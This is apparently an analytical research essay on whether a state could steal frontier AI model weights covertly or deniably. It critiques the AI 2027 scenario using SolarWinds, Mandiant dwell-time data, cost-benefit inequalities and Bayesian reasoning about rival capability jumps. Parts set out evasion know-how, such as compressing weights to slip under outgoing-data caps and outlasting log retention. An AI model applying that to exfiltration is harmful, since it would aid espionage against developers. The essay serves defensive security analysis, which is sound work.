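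A second person who replied to the reader had commented on the scenario before its release but had not written it. This respondent thought limits on outgoing data were the key reason Agent-3 and Agent-4 stay safe from theft in the story, but had since lost some confidence in those limits because models were getting smaller and compression was improving. The respondent guessed that China would steal again, taking at least what the later stages of training had added and probably the full weights too.

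### What a story needs

Scenario writers have another defence, which is that the form requires them to pick one path. The introduction to *AI 2027* says that being concrete "means depicting one of many possible futures".

The rest of this defence is inferred from how scenarios work and does not appear in the introduction. An undetected theft is awkward to narrate. If the theft in AI 2027 went unnoticed, the writers would need other causes for most of what the American government does next. AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. If the organisers keep a theft secret from the American players, those players have nothing to respond to.

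This may explain why visible thefts are common in scenarios, but it gives no reason to expect them in reality. It is an especially awkward defence for AI 2027, since the team says it aims for predictive accuracy. *Compete for Control* also shows that a story can include a theft that Washington never discovers.

### What would have to be true

The view can survive the failure of some of its arguments. Quick detection needs either a working alarm or a source inside the rival's project. Quick attribution needs that source, or a list of suspects with only one plausible name on it. The claims to test are these:

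- The weights are so large, compared with what can leave the developer's data centres, that a theft takes weeks. Anyone who knows the file size and the cap can calculate this.
- The monitoring still raises an alarm when the thief has an administrator's access. A developer can give a friendly team that access and see whether its own security staff notice.
- Only one or two states could both steal the model and benefit from it, and no other state would steal it to sell.
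- The victim's intelligence services have a source in the rival's project at the time of the theft. Outsiders can't check this beforehand.
- A leading model loses much of its value in the time that a quiet theft would take. The dates on which developers finish successive models give a rough measure.
- A state that expects exposure within weeks would still go ahead. Past operations show how much exposure states have been willing to accept.

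## The case that a capable service would steal quietly or deniably

Most critics of scenarios like AI 2027 say that foreign spies are already inside the AI companies, or that a rival would steal more than one model. Both claims could be true even if the victim noticed everything. Few people say outright that a theft of model weights would go unnoticed, so the argument for that claim has to be built from its premises.

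### Who says what

The investor Marc Andreessen comes closest to making this case. In a remark quoted in Situational Awareness, he says China downloads the American labs' research and code every night. If so, the labs either haven't noticed or can't stop it. But Andreessen calls this "my own assumption", supports it only by saying how easy ordinary industrial espionage would be, and mentions research and code but not model weights.

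Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI reached a similar view after more research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and lab executives. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, and that other powers probably have too. In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders said states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke at work that the company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did.

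If the insiders knew of actual thefts, somebody had noticed them, so the thefts were not covert. The insiders may instead have been guessing from how weak the security was, as in the joke. Harris and Harris report the claim without naming a model, date or culprit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Critics can answer that a covert theft would not appear in such a count. Another possible explanation is that earlier models were hardly worth stealing. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them, and Lohn testified in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently".

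In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence has already been inside OpenBrain for years before the alarm. The scenario is therefore compatible with most of what Harris and Harris say about penetration, even though the company notices three terabytes leaving.

In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects several thefts as AIs become more capable. When AIs speed up the labour of AI research tenfold, security will perhaps be no better than SL3, and a state that wants the model will easily be able to steal it. When AIs outperform top human experts, security may have reached SL4, but someone will probably steal the model anyway. Greenblatt expects the defences to hold only once AIs are vastly superhuman, partly because AIs will have helped to build those defences. Greenblatt would also expect the United States to steal from Chinese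 companies if they were ahead and kept their models closed.

Greenblatt does not say whether anyone would notice these thefts, and neither did the LessWrong reader who called it naive to expect only one or two. A company might lose a second model because it never learned of the first theft, or because it learned of it but couldn't fix its security in time. The AI 2027 team member who conceded that further thefts were plausible also didn't say whether they would be detected.

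### Why the best operations may be missing from the record

The critics' best premise comes from Sella Nevo, the main author of RAND's report on weights, in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo says that in a routine operation, which he calls the "quantity-over-quality version", a leading cyber power wants the result and does not much mind getting caught. A top-priority operation may use techniques that are years or even decades ahead of what outsiders know. Some of the experts whom RAND consulted thought that standard industry practice would stop such an operation by any state, while others thought that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thinks the evidence rules out the first opinion and that the second goes somewhat too far, since states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

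The public therefore knows about Chinese hacking mostly from operations whose planners did not put secrecy first. A service would probably assign better people and far more money to stealing a leading model. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders about the same bias in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). An attacker may be saving its best tools for an occasion that justifies them, so defenders should not judge their own weakness by the attacks they see when little is at stake. However, this premise has a weakness, because no number of clumsy, detected operations could count against it.

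Insiders are another reason to doubt that a theft would set off an alarm. Nevo imagines a company that lets 50 employees read the weights, and a chief executive who is 98 per cent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one would leak the file. This assumes the employees are independent, and 2 per cent may be too high for people the company has vetted. Dean estimated that 0.5 per cent of the people who hold algorithmic secrets are spies, and at that rate the chance of at least one among the 50 falls to about 22 per cent. An employee who opens a file that the job requires leaves an ordinary-looking record, but getting several terabytes out of the building is still conspicuous, so an insider solves only part of the thief's problem.

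The company may also have little reason to look hard for a theft. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably know China has got in and don't care, because better security could make them lose the race and bad security would bring them a light punishment at most. The researcher called this a guess. Another former researcher said that labs try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. If so, a company could know about a theft for some time before Washington did. The thief would escape retaliation during that time, though the company might still shut it out.

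### What secrecy is worth

A thief who stays hidden keeps its access, faces no new defences and suffers no retaliation. Axelrod and Iliev, both at the University of Michigan, offer a way to put a value on the first two. They consider a "resource", meaning any way into a particular target's systems, including an insider. Its *stealth*, S, is the probability that it still works next year if its owner uses it now. Its *persistence*, P, is the probability that it still works next year if the owner leaves it alone. The stakes, s, vary from year to year, and the owner acts only when they reach some threshold, T. The value of the resource, V, is then

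V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

where G is the average gain when the owner does act, and w is a discount for having to wait a year.

In one of their examples, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. If the resource's stealth is only 0.1, the owner does best to wait for stakes of at least 3, and the resource is worth 4.29. If its stealth is 0.8, the owner should use it every year, and it is worth 12.50, nearly three times as much. The Chinese planners in AI 2027 act like the owner of a low-stealth resource when they pass up the chance to steal Agent-1 and wait for Agent-2.

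Some of what an AI company holds is especially valuable to a thief whom nobody suspects. Lohn gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released for general use in April 2026. China could not try it out, so it would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also had a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws that nobody had fixed. If a company knew that a foreign service had its list, it could press software makers to fix the most dangerous flaws first.

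National security professionals described a longer operation to Harris and Harris. In their scenario, an American lab gets close to superintelligence. China notices, copies what it needs, and then sabotages the lab's work in a way it can disguise or deny, while its own leading companies finish building superintelligence. The sabotage probably depends on keeping access to the lab after the theft, and China could lose that access if the lab detected the theft right away.

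Exposure has not always hurt China much, however. Axelrod and Iliev describe years of Chinese espionage against American industry that the victims often discovered. The espionage caused enough hostility that in 2013 President Obama's national security adviser called cyber security "key to the future" of relations between the two countries. It continued because many of the targets had neglected their defences, and discovery brought no punishment that China found too severe.

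Keeping access also uses up resources. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that states will still want a lasting presence in the networks they spy on, but notes that an attacker with only a few unknown flaws to exploit may be unwise to use them to stay inside. The longer a quiet thief waits, the greater the chance that another attacker will find the same flaw, use it carelessly and alert the victim.

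### A theft with somebody else to blame

Deniable theft is a more modest claim, since it allows that the victim may find out the next morning.

A departing employee makes a good suspect because they have an obvious private motive, such as money or a better job. Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that two Chinese companies received secrets from a former Google engineer accused of taking AI code, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A state that wanted the same files could let a company receive them and collect them later. Investigators who had identified the employee and the company would still have to show that a government was behind the theft.

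An intelligence service could use a private company as cover. In February 2026, Just Security reports, Anthropic revealed that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic still noticed and named the companies, which counts against the idea that copying on this scale goes unseen, at least for distillation. But naming the companies does not show that the Chinese state was involved, and a deniable operation is meant to make that link hard to establish. Beijing could say that private firms had broken another firm's terms of service.

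Criminals are less convincing suspects, because an amateur or an ordinary criminal gang could hardly steal a model from a company that has reached SL4. Good security therefore shortens the list of suspects even when it fails to stop the theft. The known leaks of weights did come from individuals. Nevo says that Meta was giving its Llama model to almost anyone who asked when someone put it online in 2023, and that an employee of one of Mistral's customers anonymously uploaded the French company's model in 2024. But neither developer had guarded its file closely.

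Another state is harder to rule out as the thief. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, Russian intelligence used one company's software to get into more than 200 organisations and went unnoticed for about 14 months. During the same period, China was exploiting a flaw in the same company's software to reach several American government agencies. Nevo regards the overlap as something of a coincidence. But a leading AI developer would attract every capable service at once, just as Russia and China both go after OpenBrain's model in AI 2027.

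Deniability is worth less to the thief than secrecy, because a company that knows its weights were stolen will tighten its security even if it can't identify the thief. A thief that can plausibly deny the theft may escape retaliation, but it will probably lose its access.

### Speed against secrecy

Suppose a service can either copy a model now, in a way the victim will notice and trace, or take *d* extra months and do it quietly. Let W be what the model is worth to the service today, and R the harm it would suffer from retaliation. The fast theft is worth W − R.

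The quiet theft loses some value, *v*, for each month of delay. With probability *q* it stays hidden, and the thief keeps its access, which is worth A. Otherwise the victim finds out and retaliates. On average the quiet theft brings in W − vd + qA − (1 − q)R. It is the better choice when

W − vd + qA − (1 − q)R > W − R

which simplifies to

q(A + R) > v × d.

W drops out. A model's high value gives a thief a reason to steal it but not, by itself, a reason to hurry. The choice depends on how much the thief loses by getting the model later.

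This example measures gains and losses in months of the thief's ordinary research progress, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of staying hidden is 0.6, continued access is worth 6 months, retaliation would set the thief back 4 months, and the quiet method takes 3 months longer. The left side is then 0.6 × (6 + 4) = 6. Under slow AI progress, the stolen model speeds up the thief's research by half, so the thief loses half a month of progress for each month it waits. For fast progress, Banerjee imagines an unreleased model called GPT-8 that multiplies the speed of AI research by five. A thief who otherwise works at the ordinary speed loses four months of progress for each month it waits.

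| | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each month's delay (v) | 0.5 months | 4 months |
| Cost of the whole delay (v × d) | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| Gain from secrecy, q(A + R) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Better choice | Quiet theft | Fast theft |

The table holds A constant, which is questionable because when AI improves quickly, the next model is worth more too, and so is the access that would let a thief copy it. In the fast case, quiet theft becomes the better choice again if continued access is worth more than 16 months. Whether it could be worth that much depends on how long the access would last as the company improved its defences.

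The theft of Agent-2 falls between the two columns. In the scenario, China loses about a month and a half of progress for each month it waits, so a three-month delay would set it back 4.5 months. With the other numbers unchanged, the gain from secrecy is 6 months, so the planners should have stolen the model quietly. But retaliation in these stories is mild. The American cyberattack in *Arms Race* sets China's project back by one month, and if R is 1, the gain from secrecy falls to 4.2 months and the fast theft is slightly better. A hurried, visible theft is therefore reasonable in AI 2027 if the thieves expect a weak response, but questionable if they fear a strong one.

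The value of *v* also depends on what the thief believes. Lohn argues that China has a different goal from the American companies, which want the most capable system above all else. Chinese companies offer free models that are good enough for many uses, and they aim for the widest possible adoption. Beijing has apparently accepted chip shortages to build up its own industry, and Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind. A leadership that accepts such a lag has less reason to risk exposure to save three months. If AI progress became fast enough for Beijing to see those three months as decisive, it would have to reconsider.

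Critics can also dispute *d*. A service that has been inside a company for years may have done its slow preparation before the model existed, and would then need few extra months once training ended. If *d* is zero, quiet theft is the better choice whenever there is any chance of staying hidden. A limit on outgoing data helps the defender most against such a service, because preparation cannot remove the delay it imposes.

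The fast theft may also have some chance, *p*, of staying hidden. The condition for quiet theft then becomes (q − p)(A + R) > v × d, which is harder to meet. Making the theft deniable may also take very little extra time, because the thief needs only an insider with a private motive or a route that leads investigators to someone else. A service in a hurry can give up on keeping its access and still try to avoid retaliation. If AI progress is fast, critics therefore have a better case that China would steal quickly and deny it than that it would steal slowly to avoid detection.

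### One chance or many

Banerjee thinks a thief may get only one chance but could well get many, a view that lies between the two camps. The thief would be limited to one chance only if the company noticed the theft and its repairs worked.

If the thief has only one chance, A in the inequality is close to zero. Secrecy then protects the thief only from retaliation, and its value falls from 6 months to 2.4 with the numbers above. A quiet theft is still better when AI progress is slow, but a fast one is better when the target is Agent-2.

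The thief does not know how many chances it will get, but it can copy quietly for as long as that works, then quickly take whatever is left when it fears discovery. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes a similar incentive to use a capability before somebody else exposes it. A company that catches a large, hurried transfer would have to ask what the same intruder had already taken.

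## Can a theft go unseen, and for how long?

A developer can detect a theft during the copying or afterwards. The size of the weight file mainly affects detection during the copying. The best guide to detection afterwards is how long state spies have stayed hidden in other organisations' networks.

### How much a transfer stands out

In AI 2027, thieves copy Agent-2's 2.5 terabytes in less than two hours, an average of at least 347 megabytes a second. A three-month theft of Agent-3 under OpenBrain's later limits would average about 1.3 megabytes a second, roughly 270 times slower.

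Whether anyone notices a theft depends on what other data is leaving the data centre. OpenBrain can send out 100 gigabytes a second, but the AI Futures Project doesn't say how much of that capacity it normally uses. Suppose normal traffic is one gigabyte a second, or 1 per cent of capacity.

| | Agent-2, fast theft | Agent-3, slow theft |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 2.5 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
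| Duration | 2 hours | 90 days |
| Average rate | 347 megabytes a second | 1.3 megabytes a second |
| Share of a capacity of 100 gigabytes a second | 0.35% | 0.0013% |
| Increase over normal traffic of 1 gigabyte a second | 35% | 0.13% |

A monitor could plausibly flag a 35 per cent jump early in the morning. The peak would probably be higher, because the two hours include breaking into the servers, and each part of the file takes less than five minutes to leave. If all the parts left in the same five minutes, the rate would be about 8.3 gigabytes a second, more than eight times the normal traffic. An increase of 0.13 per cent, however, would be indistinguishable from ordinary day-to-day variation.

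That comparison is unfair to the defender, though, because OpenBrain also cut ordinary traffic when it closed connections to slow such a theft. If normal traffic fell to 10 megabytes a second, the slow theft would add 13 per cent to it, every day for three months. A cap on outgoing data therefore delays the thief and also removes much of the traffic that would have hidden the transfer.

Researchers reported in January 2026 that a thief could compress a model's weights 16 to 100 times with little loss. Under the cap in AI 2027, sending them out would then take between one and six days instead of ninety. To make it take ninety days again, OpenBrain would have to lower the cap to between 13 and 80 kilobytes a second. Even the higher limit allows only about 13,000 words of plain text a second, enough for a few hundred customers reading answers at the same time. A developer that keeps its best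 model for internal research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3, could accept such a limit more easily than one that sells access to it.

### SolarWinds

A thief who needs three months to copy a file must stay unnoticed for at least that long. Russian intelligence stayed hidden for much longer in the SolarWinds operation.

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Intruders had entered the company's own network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. They made a trial change to Orion that September, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). In February 2020 they began inserting hidden code, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to nearly 18,000 customers in a software update. The intruders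 then chose which customers to spy on, including nine US federal agencies.

Earlier in 2020, the security firm Volexity investigated a break-in at an American think tank and concluded that the attackers had probably got in through the think tank's SolarWinds server. Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020) recounts that Volexity could not work out exactly how the breach had happened, so it was "not in a position" to report it to SolarWinds.

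Another victim, the security company FireEye, made the discovery. In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, according to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc.* (Mandia, 2021), but FireEye's staff followed this one up and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

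More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. They concluded that a state was probably behind the intrusion, and on 8 December the company said so publicly, without naming a country. It still did not know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting nearly every other lead, its investigators took the SolarWinds software apart and found the hidden code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the finding the next day.

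Mandia told Congress that the other corporate victims did not know anyone had broken in until the authorities or a business partner informed them. The American government had not known either. On 16 December the FBI and two other agencies said they had become aware of the campaign "over the course of the past several days", in a statement reprinted in Marañon (2020), *Document*.

The US government took four more months to formally accuse Russia. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), published on 13 December, identified the intruders only by a tracking number. On 5 January 2021, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) described them as "likely Russian in origin". The formal accusation came on 15 April, when officials in the White House's *Background Press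 Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021) named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and said the intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgement. FireEye's report did not link the intruders to a known Russian group until it was updated in May 2022.

Intruders first entered SolarWinds' network almost two years before the company heard from FireEye. This is strong evidence that a leading intelligence service can stay hidden for longer than any theft in AI 2027 would take. It is weaker evidence that a theft of model weights would go unseen, because the intruders copied a great deal of data but took it from many organisations, much of it as emails and documents, so no single victim had to miss one enormous file leaving its network.

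FireEye's business was finding intruders, and its staff followed up on a minor alert about an employee's new phone. If the phone had seemed too ordinary to ask about, the operation might have continued for months. An AI developer that hopes to notice a state's spies needs to be more like FireEye than like the other victims.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that outsiders still did not fully know what the intruders had taken, partly because governments keep such details secret and companies play them down. More than a year after the intrusion was discovered, auditors still thought the intruders might have hidden footholds in federal networks, according to SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. An AI developer could likewise know that a foreign service had been inside its systems but not whether it had copied the weights.

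### Two weeks or a year

Mandiant, a security company that Mandia founded and Google now owns, publishes yearly figures on the intrusions it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time, or how long an intruder was present before being detected, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, insiders who get hired by foreign companies under false identities.

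One group of intrusions, which investigators call BRICKSTORM after the malicious program left on victims' systems, lasted much longer. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, found that the intruders, whom they suspect of links to China, went undetected in American organisations for 393 days on average. The victims included law firms and technology companies. In several cases the intruders downloaded code from a victim's internal repositories, which is close to what a thief of algorithmic secrets would do. After one victim started investigating, the intruders installed a new copy of the program, set to stay silent for months.

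The 14-day figure is a poor guide to spying because it includes many attacks by criminals who want the victim to know. Ransomware criminals lock or steal data and then demand payment, but an intelligence service has no ransom to collect and so lacks that reason to reveal itself. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attackers were the first to tell the victim in 14 per cent of all cases and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. The victim's own staff found the first evidence in 52 per cent of all cases, and an outsider told the victim in the remaining 34 per cent.

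### The same formula, opposite answers

A simple model turns these figures into the chance that a victim has found an intruder by a given day. It assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every day, however long the intruder has already been there. The probability of discovery by day T is then

P(T) = 1 − exp(−T/m)

where m is the mean dwell time. In this model the median is about 0.69 times the mean, so Mandiant's medians of 14 and 122 days correspond to means of about 20.2 and 176 days. The BRICKSTORM figure is already a mean.

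| Chance of discovery by | All intrusions (m = 20.2) | Espionage (m = 176) | BRICKSTORM (m = 393) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Day 30 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Day 300 | over 99.9% | 82% | 53% |

Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month. That is likely if stealing a model is like the average intrusion, but the odds are more than five to one against it if the theft is like espionage. The columns differ only in their reference class, the group of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. A state's theft of weights for its own use should be classed as espionage, so the second and third columns are the better starting point.

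The ten security professionals Dean polled gave a 46.9 per cent chance of discovery in under a month. In this model, that corresponds to a mean time to discovery of about 47 days, which is between the figures for all intrusions and for espionage. They may have expected an AI company to be better at finding spies than most victims are, or they may have been thinking of a more ordinary intrusion.

The model also applies to the slow theft of Agent-3. The chance that an intruder stays hidden for 90 days is about 1 per cent in the first column, 60 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. A three-month delay would therefore expose almost any ordinary intruder, but often not a state's spies. The spies would also need time to prepare, which lowers their chances somewhat.

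None of the columns makes the same-morning alarm in AI 2027 likely. For discovery within a day to be more likely than not, the mean dwell time would have to be under 35 hours. But dwell time counts from the intruder's entry, and the spies in the scenario are detected because of the copying. Most intruders never do anything as conspicuous as sending out terabytes.

The model can allow for this by giving the copying its own chance, *a*, of setting off an alarm at once. If T now counts the days since the copying, and the intruder stays in the network afterwards, the chance of discovery becomes

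P(T) = 1 − (1 − a) × exp(−T/m)

If *a* is one half and *m* is the espionage figure of 176 days, the chance of discovery is 50 per cent on the first day, 58 per cent by day 30 and 91 per cent by day 300. Almost all of the first-day figure comes from *a* rather than from the dwell-time statistics, so someone who believes in the early-morning alarm can accept every number Mandiant has published and still think that *a* is high.

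There is no known case of espionage in which someone stole a closely guarded file of this size, so past cases cannot give a value for *a*. The traffic arithmetic gives some idea of it. A jump in traffic of 35 per cent or more suggests a high value if the monitoring works, and an increase of 0.13 per cent suggests a low one.

### Thefts that never enter the figures

Dwell-time statistics include only detected intrusions. A spy who has been inside a company for five years isn't counted until the company finds them. The true mean for espionage is therefore probably longer than 176 days, though nobody can say by how much. In September 2025, when the average for the BRICKSTORM cases was 393 days, Google warned that companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. That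 average may therefore have been incomplete too.

Some short intrusions are also missing from Mandiant's data. A company that catches an intruder on the first day may handle it alone and never call Mandiant. If there are many such companies, the published medians are too long. This probably affects the figure for ordinary crime more than the one for espionage, since a company that realises a foreign state has broken in has more reason to ask for help.

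An intruder may also leave before anyone looks. Kutscher writes that companies commonly keep network records for 90 days, which is far too short for a year-long intrusion. In many BRICKSTORM cases, Yoder and colleagues could not tell how the intruders had first got in because the evidence no longer existed. GAO found that uneven record-keeping also limited the evidence that the federal agencies hit through SolarWinds could collect.

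The chance of discovering a model's theft may therefore stop rising once the developer deletes its records. Suppose a thief copies the weights and leaves without setting off an alarm, and the developer deletes its records after 90 days. Even if the developer searched those records as effectively as victims of espionage usually find an active spy, it would have a 40 per cent chance of discovering the theft before the records were gone. After that, it would have to learn of the theft in some other way. Keeping the records for a year would raise the chance to 87 per cent. Old backups also help. In several BRICKSTORM cases, investigators used them to find a program that the intruders had removed from the victim's systems.

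### Are AI developers better watched?

An AI developer can keep its most valuable file on a limited number of servers that few people need to read from directly, while an ordinary company has to protect thousands of documents and mailboxes that its staff open all day. Unusual access is therefore easier to spot at the AI developer, which is a good reason to expect a shorter dwell time than the espionage figure.

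The developers may not have used this advantage much yet. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people trying to make SL5 protection possible for American labs. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though this would probably become rarer. These are one well-placed person's impressions, and security may have improved in the year and a half since.

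AI could shorten dwell times as well. If AI monitors made discovery ten times as likely on any given day, the mean for espionage would fall from 176 days to 17.6, and the chance of finding the intruder within 30 days would rise from 16 per cent to 82. Dean's one-month estimate would then look reasonable, but the chance of discovery on the first day would still be under 6 per cent. The monitors would have to be about 122 times as effective as today's defences to make discovery within a day more likely than not, unless the copying itself set off an alarm.

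The intruders will have AI too. Mandiant found that attackers in 2025 were using it mainly to save time, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. We can therefore infer little from its dwell times about how long intruders would go undetected in a network where capable AIs work for both sides.

The SolarWinds breach suggests where AI would help the defender. FireEye's first clue was the kind of alert that usually means nothing, and an AI could follow up every such alert. Volexity had a suspect server but could not show how the intruders had used it. FireEye could show this only by reverse-engineering the software, which required rare skills. A developer with many copies of a strong model could do the same work far more often. But the developer would have to be willing to examine software it already trusted, including the software that runs its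 own monitors.

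## Would using the stolen model give the thief away?

A thief who left no trace on the developer's network still has to run the model to benefit from it. Outsiders might then notice that the thief's AI has suddenly improved, a spy might report where the improvement came from, or the developer might recognise its own model.

### What a sudden jump proves

A jump in a rival's abilities is evidence of theft only to the extent that a theft makes such a jump likelier. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. If T stands for a theft and J for the jump, then

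P(T | J) = P(J | T) × P(T) / [P(J | T) × P(T) + P(J | no T) × P(no T)]

Here P(T) is the probability assigned to a theft before anyone saw the jump, and P(J | T) is the probability of the jump if there was a theft.

Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival has stolen a leading model at 10 per cent, and a jump in the rival's capabilities is three times as likely after a theft as without one. If they then see such a jump, the odds of theft rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. The analysts should now take theft seriously, but it is still less likely than not.

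The factor of three depends on what else could have caused the jump. The rival may have done good research itself, distilled the leading models, or built on models that other developers had published. The table splits the same example among these explanations, using invented numbers.

| Main source of the rival's progress | Probability before the jump | Chance of such a jump | Probability after the jump |
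|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Distillation | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Open models | 20% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Its own research | 30% | 10% | 12.5% |

Distillation is still the likelier explanation for a jump, even though theft is twice as likely to produce one, because the analysts already thought distillation was common. If they could rule it out, the probability of theft would rise from 25 to 50 per cent. A developer that stops outsiders from distilling its models therefore also makes a jump stronger evidence of theft. If there were no jump, the probability of theft would fall from 10 per cent to about 5.

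Analysts have good reason to put distillation high on the list. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*, published by the Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, the examples DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model contained only 6.4 billion.

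### How officials explained real jumps

In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that it still lagged behind the leading American models and took it as a sign of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector". In spring 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, by then the most capable Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

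Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026, was more of a shock. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, and that American AI leaders and policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Fable 5 and of getting restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. Another official spoke of a "heist", but both officials were describing distillation, and the US agencies' advisory that September was also about distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line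 on China* (2026), the White House now treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT.

Moonshot's defenders pointed to the dates. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee joking that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, counting from 1 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before K3's. That is probably still too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it might be enough for the last stages of training. The Center for a New American Security notes that during an earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new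 Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The timing of a rival's jump in capability would be a poor defence against a charge of stealing the weights, because a thief could take them before the model launches. If the jump comes too early for distillation to explain it, analysts should be more suspicious of theft, though the rival's own research also becomes a more likely explanation.

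K3's uneven abilities suggest that it was not stolen. American and British government testers found it well behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. An outsider who distils a model gets the skills they ask it about, whereas a thief who copies its file gets all of them. But the evidence is thin, since the American tester, CAISI, based its estimate of K3's cyber abilities on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Center for a New American Security also warns against reading much into uneven abilities. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but their developers may have either distilled the first skill or simply spent their limited resources on it.

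Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights. A thief who published a stolen model's weights would give the victim the best possible evidence. If a thief is a tenth as likely to publish as an innocent developer or a distiller, the 25 per cent in the example falls to about 3 per cent.

### A jump that nobody sees

In July 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk imagined a larger jump in *China's Mythos Moment*. In each of its three scenarios, the real Chinese company Z.ai builds a fictional model, GLM 6, that matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding unknown software flaws. No one steals weights in any of the scenarios.

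In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Security specialists discover what it can do a few days later, and the American government denounces China for distilling. If Z.ai had in fact stolen Mythos, Anthropic could have checked the published weights. In the second scenario, ministries and state-owned companies get the model first, and the public later gets a restricted version that people can query but not download.

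In the third scenario, the Chinese state keeps the full model to itself, while Z.ai sells a weakened version and still looks like an ordinary company. Parts of the deal leak to Reuters, but there is no proof that Z.ai has made anything transformative. Cyberattacks then begin against countries less prepared than the United States. Paraguay drops its recognition of Taiwan after intruders get into its citizen records, and European companies that supply the chip industry report far more attacks. The victims can see that somebody has become better at hacking, but they can learn little from this about which model was used and nothing about where it came from.

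ChinaTalk's four contributors put the chance of this third outcome at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. Irene Zhang, who gave the highest figure, added "even though we won't find out". She argues that a model is easier to hide than the mines and factories of China's older secret programmes. Nobody has a confident estimate of how much computing power China has, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

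This complicates the use of Bayes' rule, because an analyst who sees no jump in China's public models can't conclude that there was no jump. The analyst therefore shouldn't cut the probability of theft to 5 per cent.

### A source inside the project

Zhang thinks people would be the weak point of a secret project. China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked or studied abroad.

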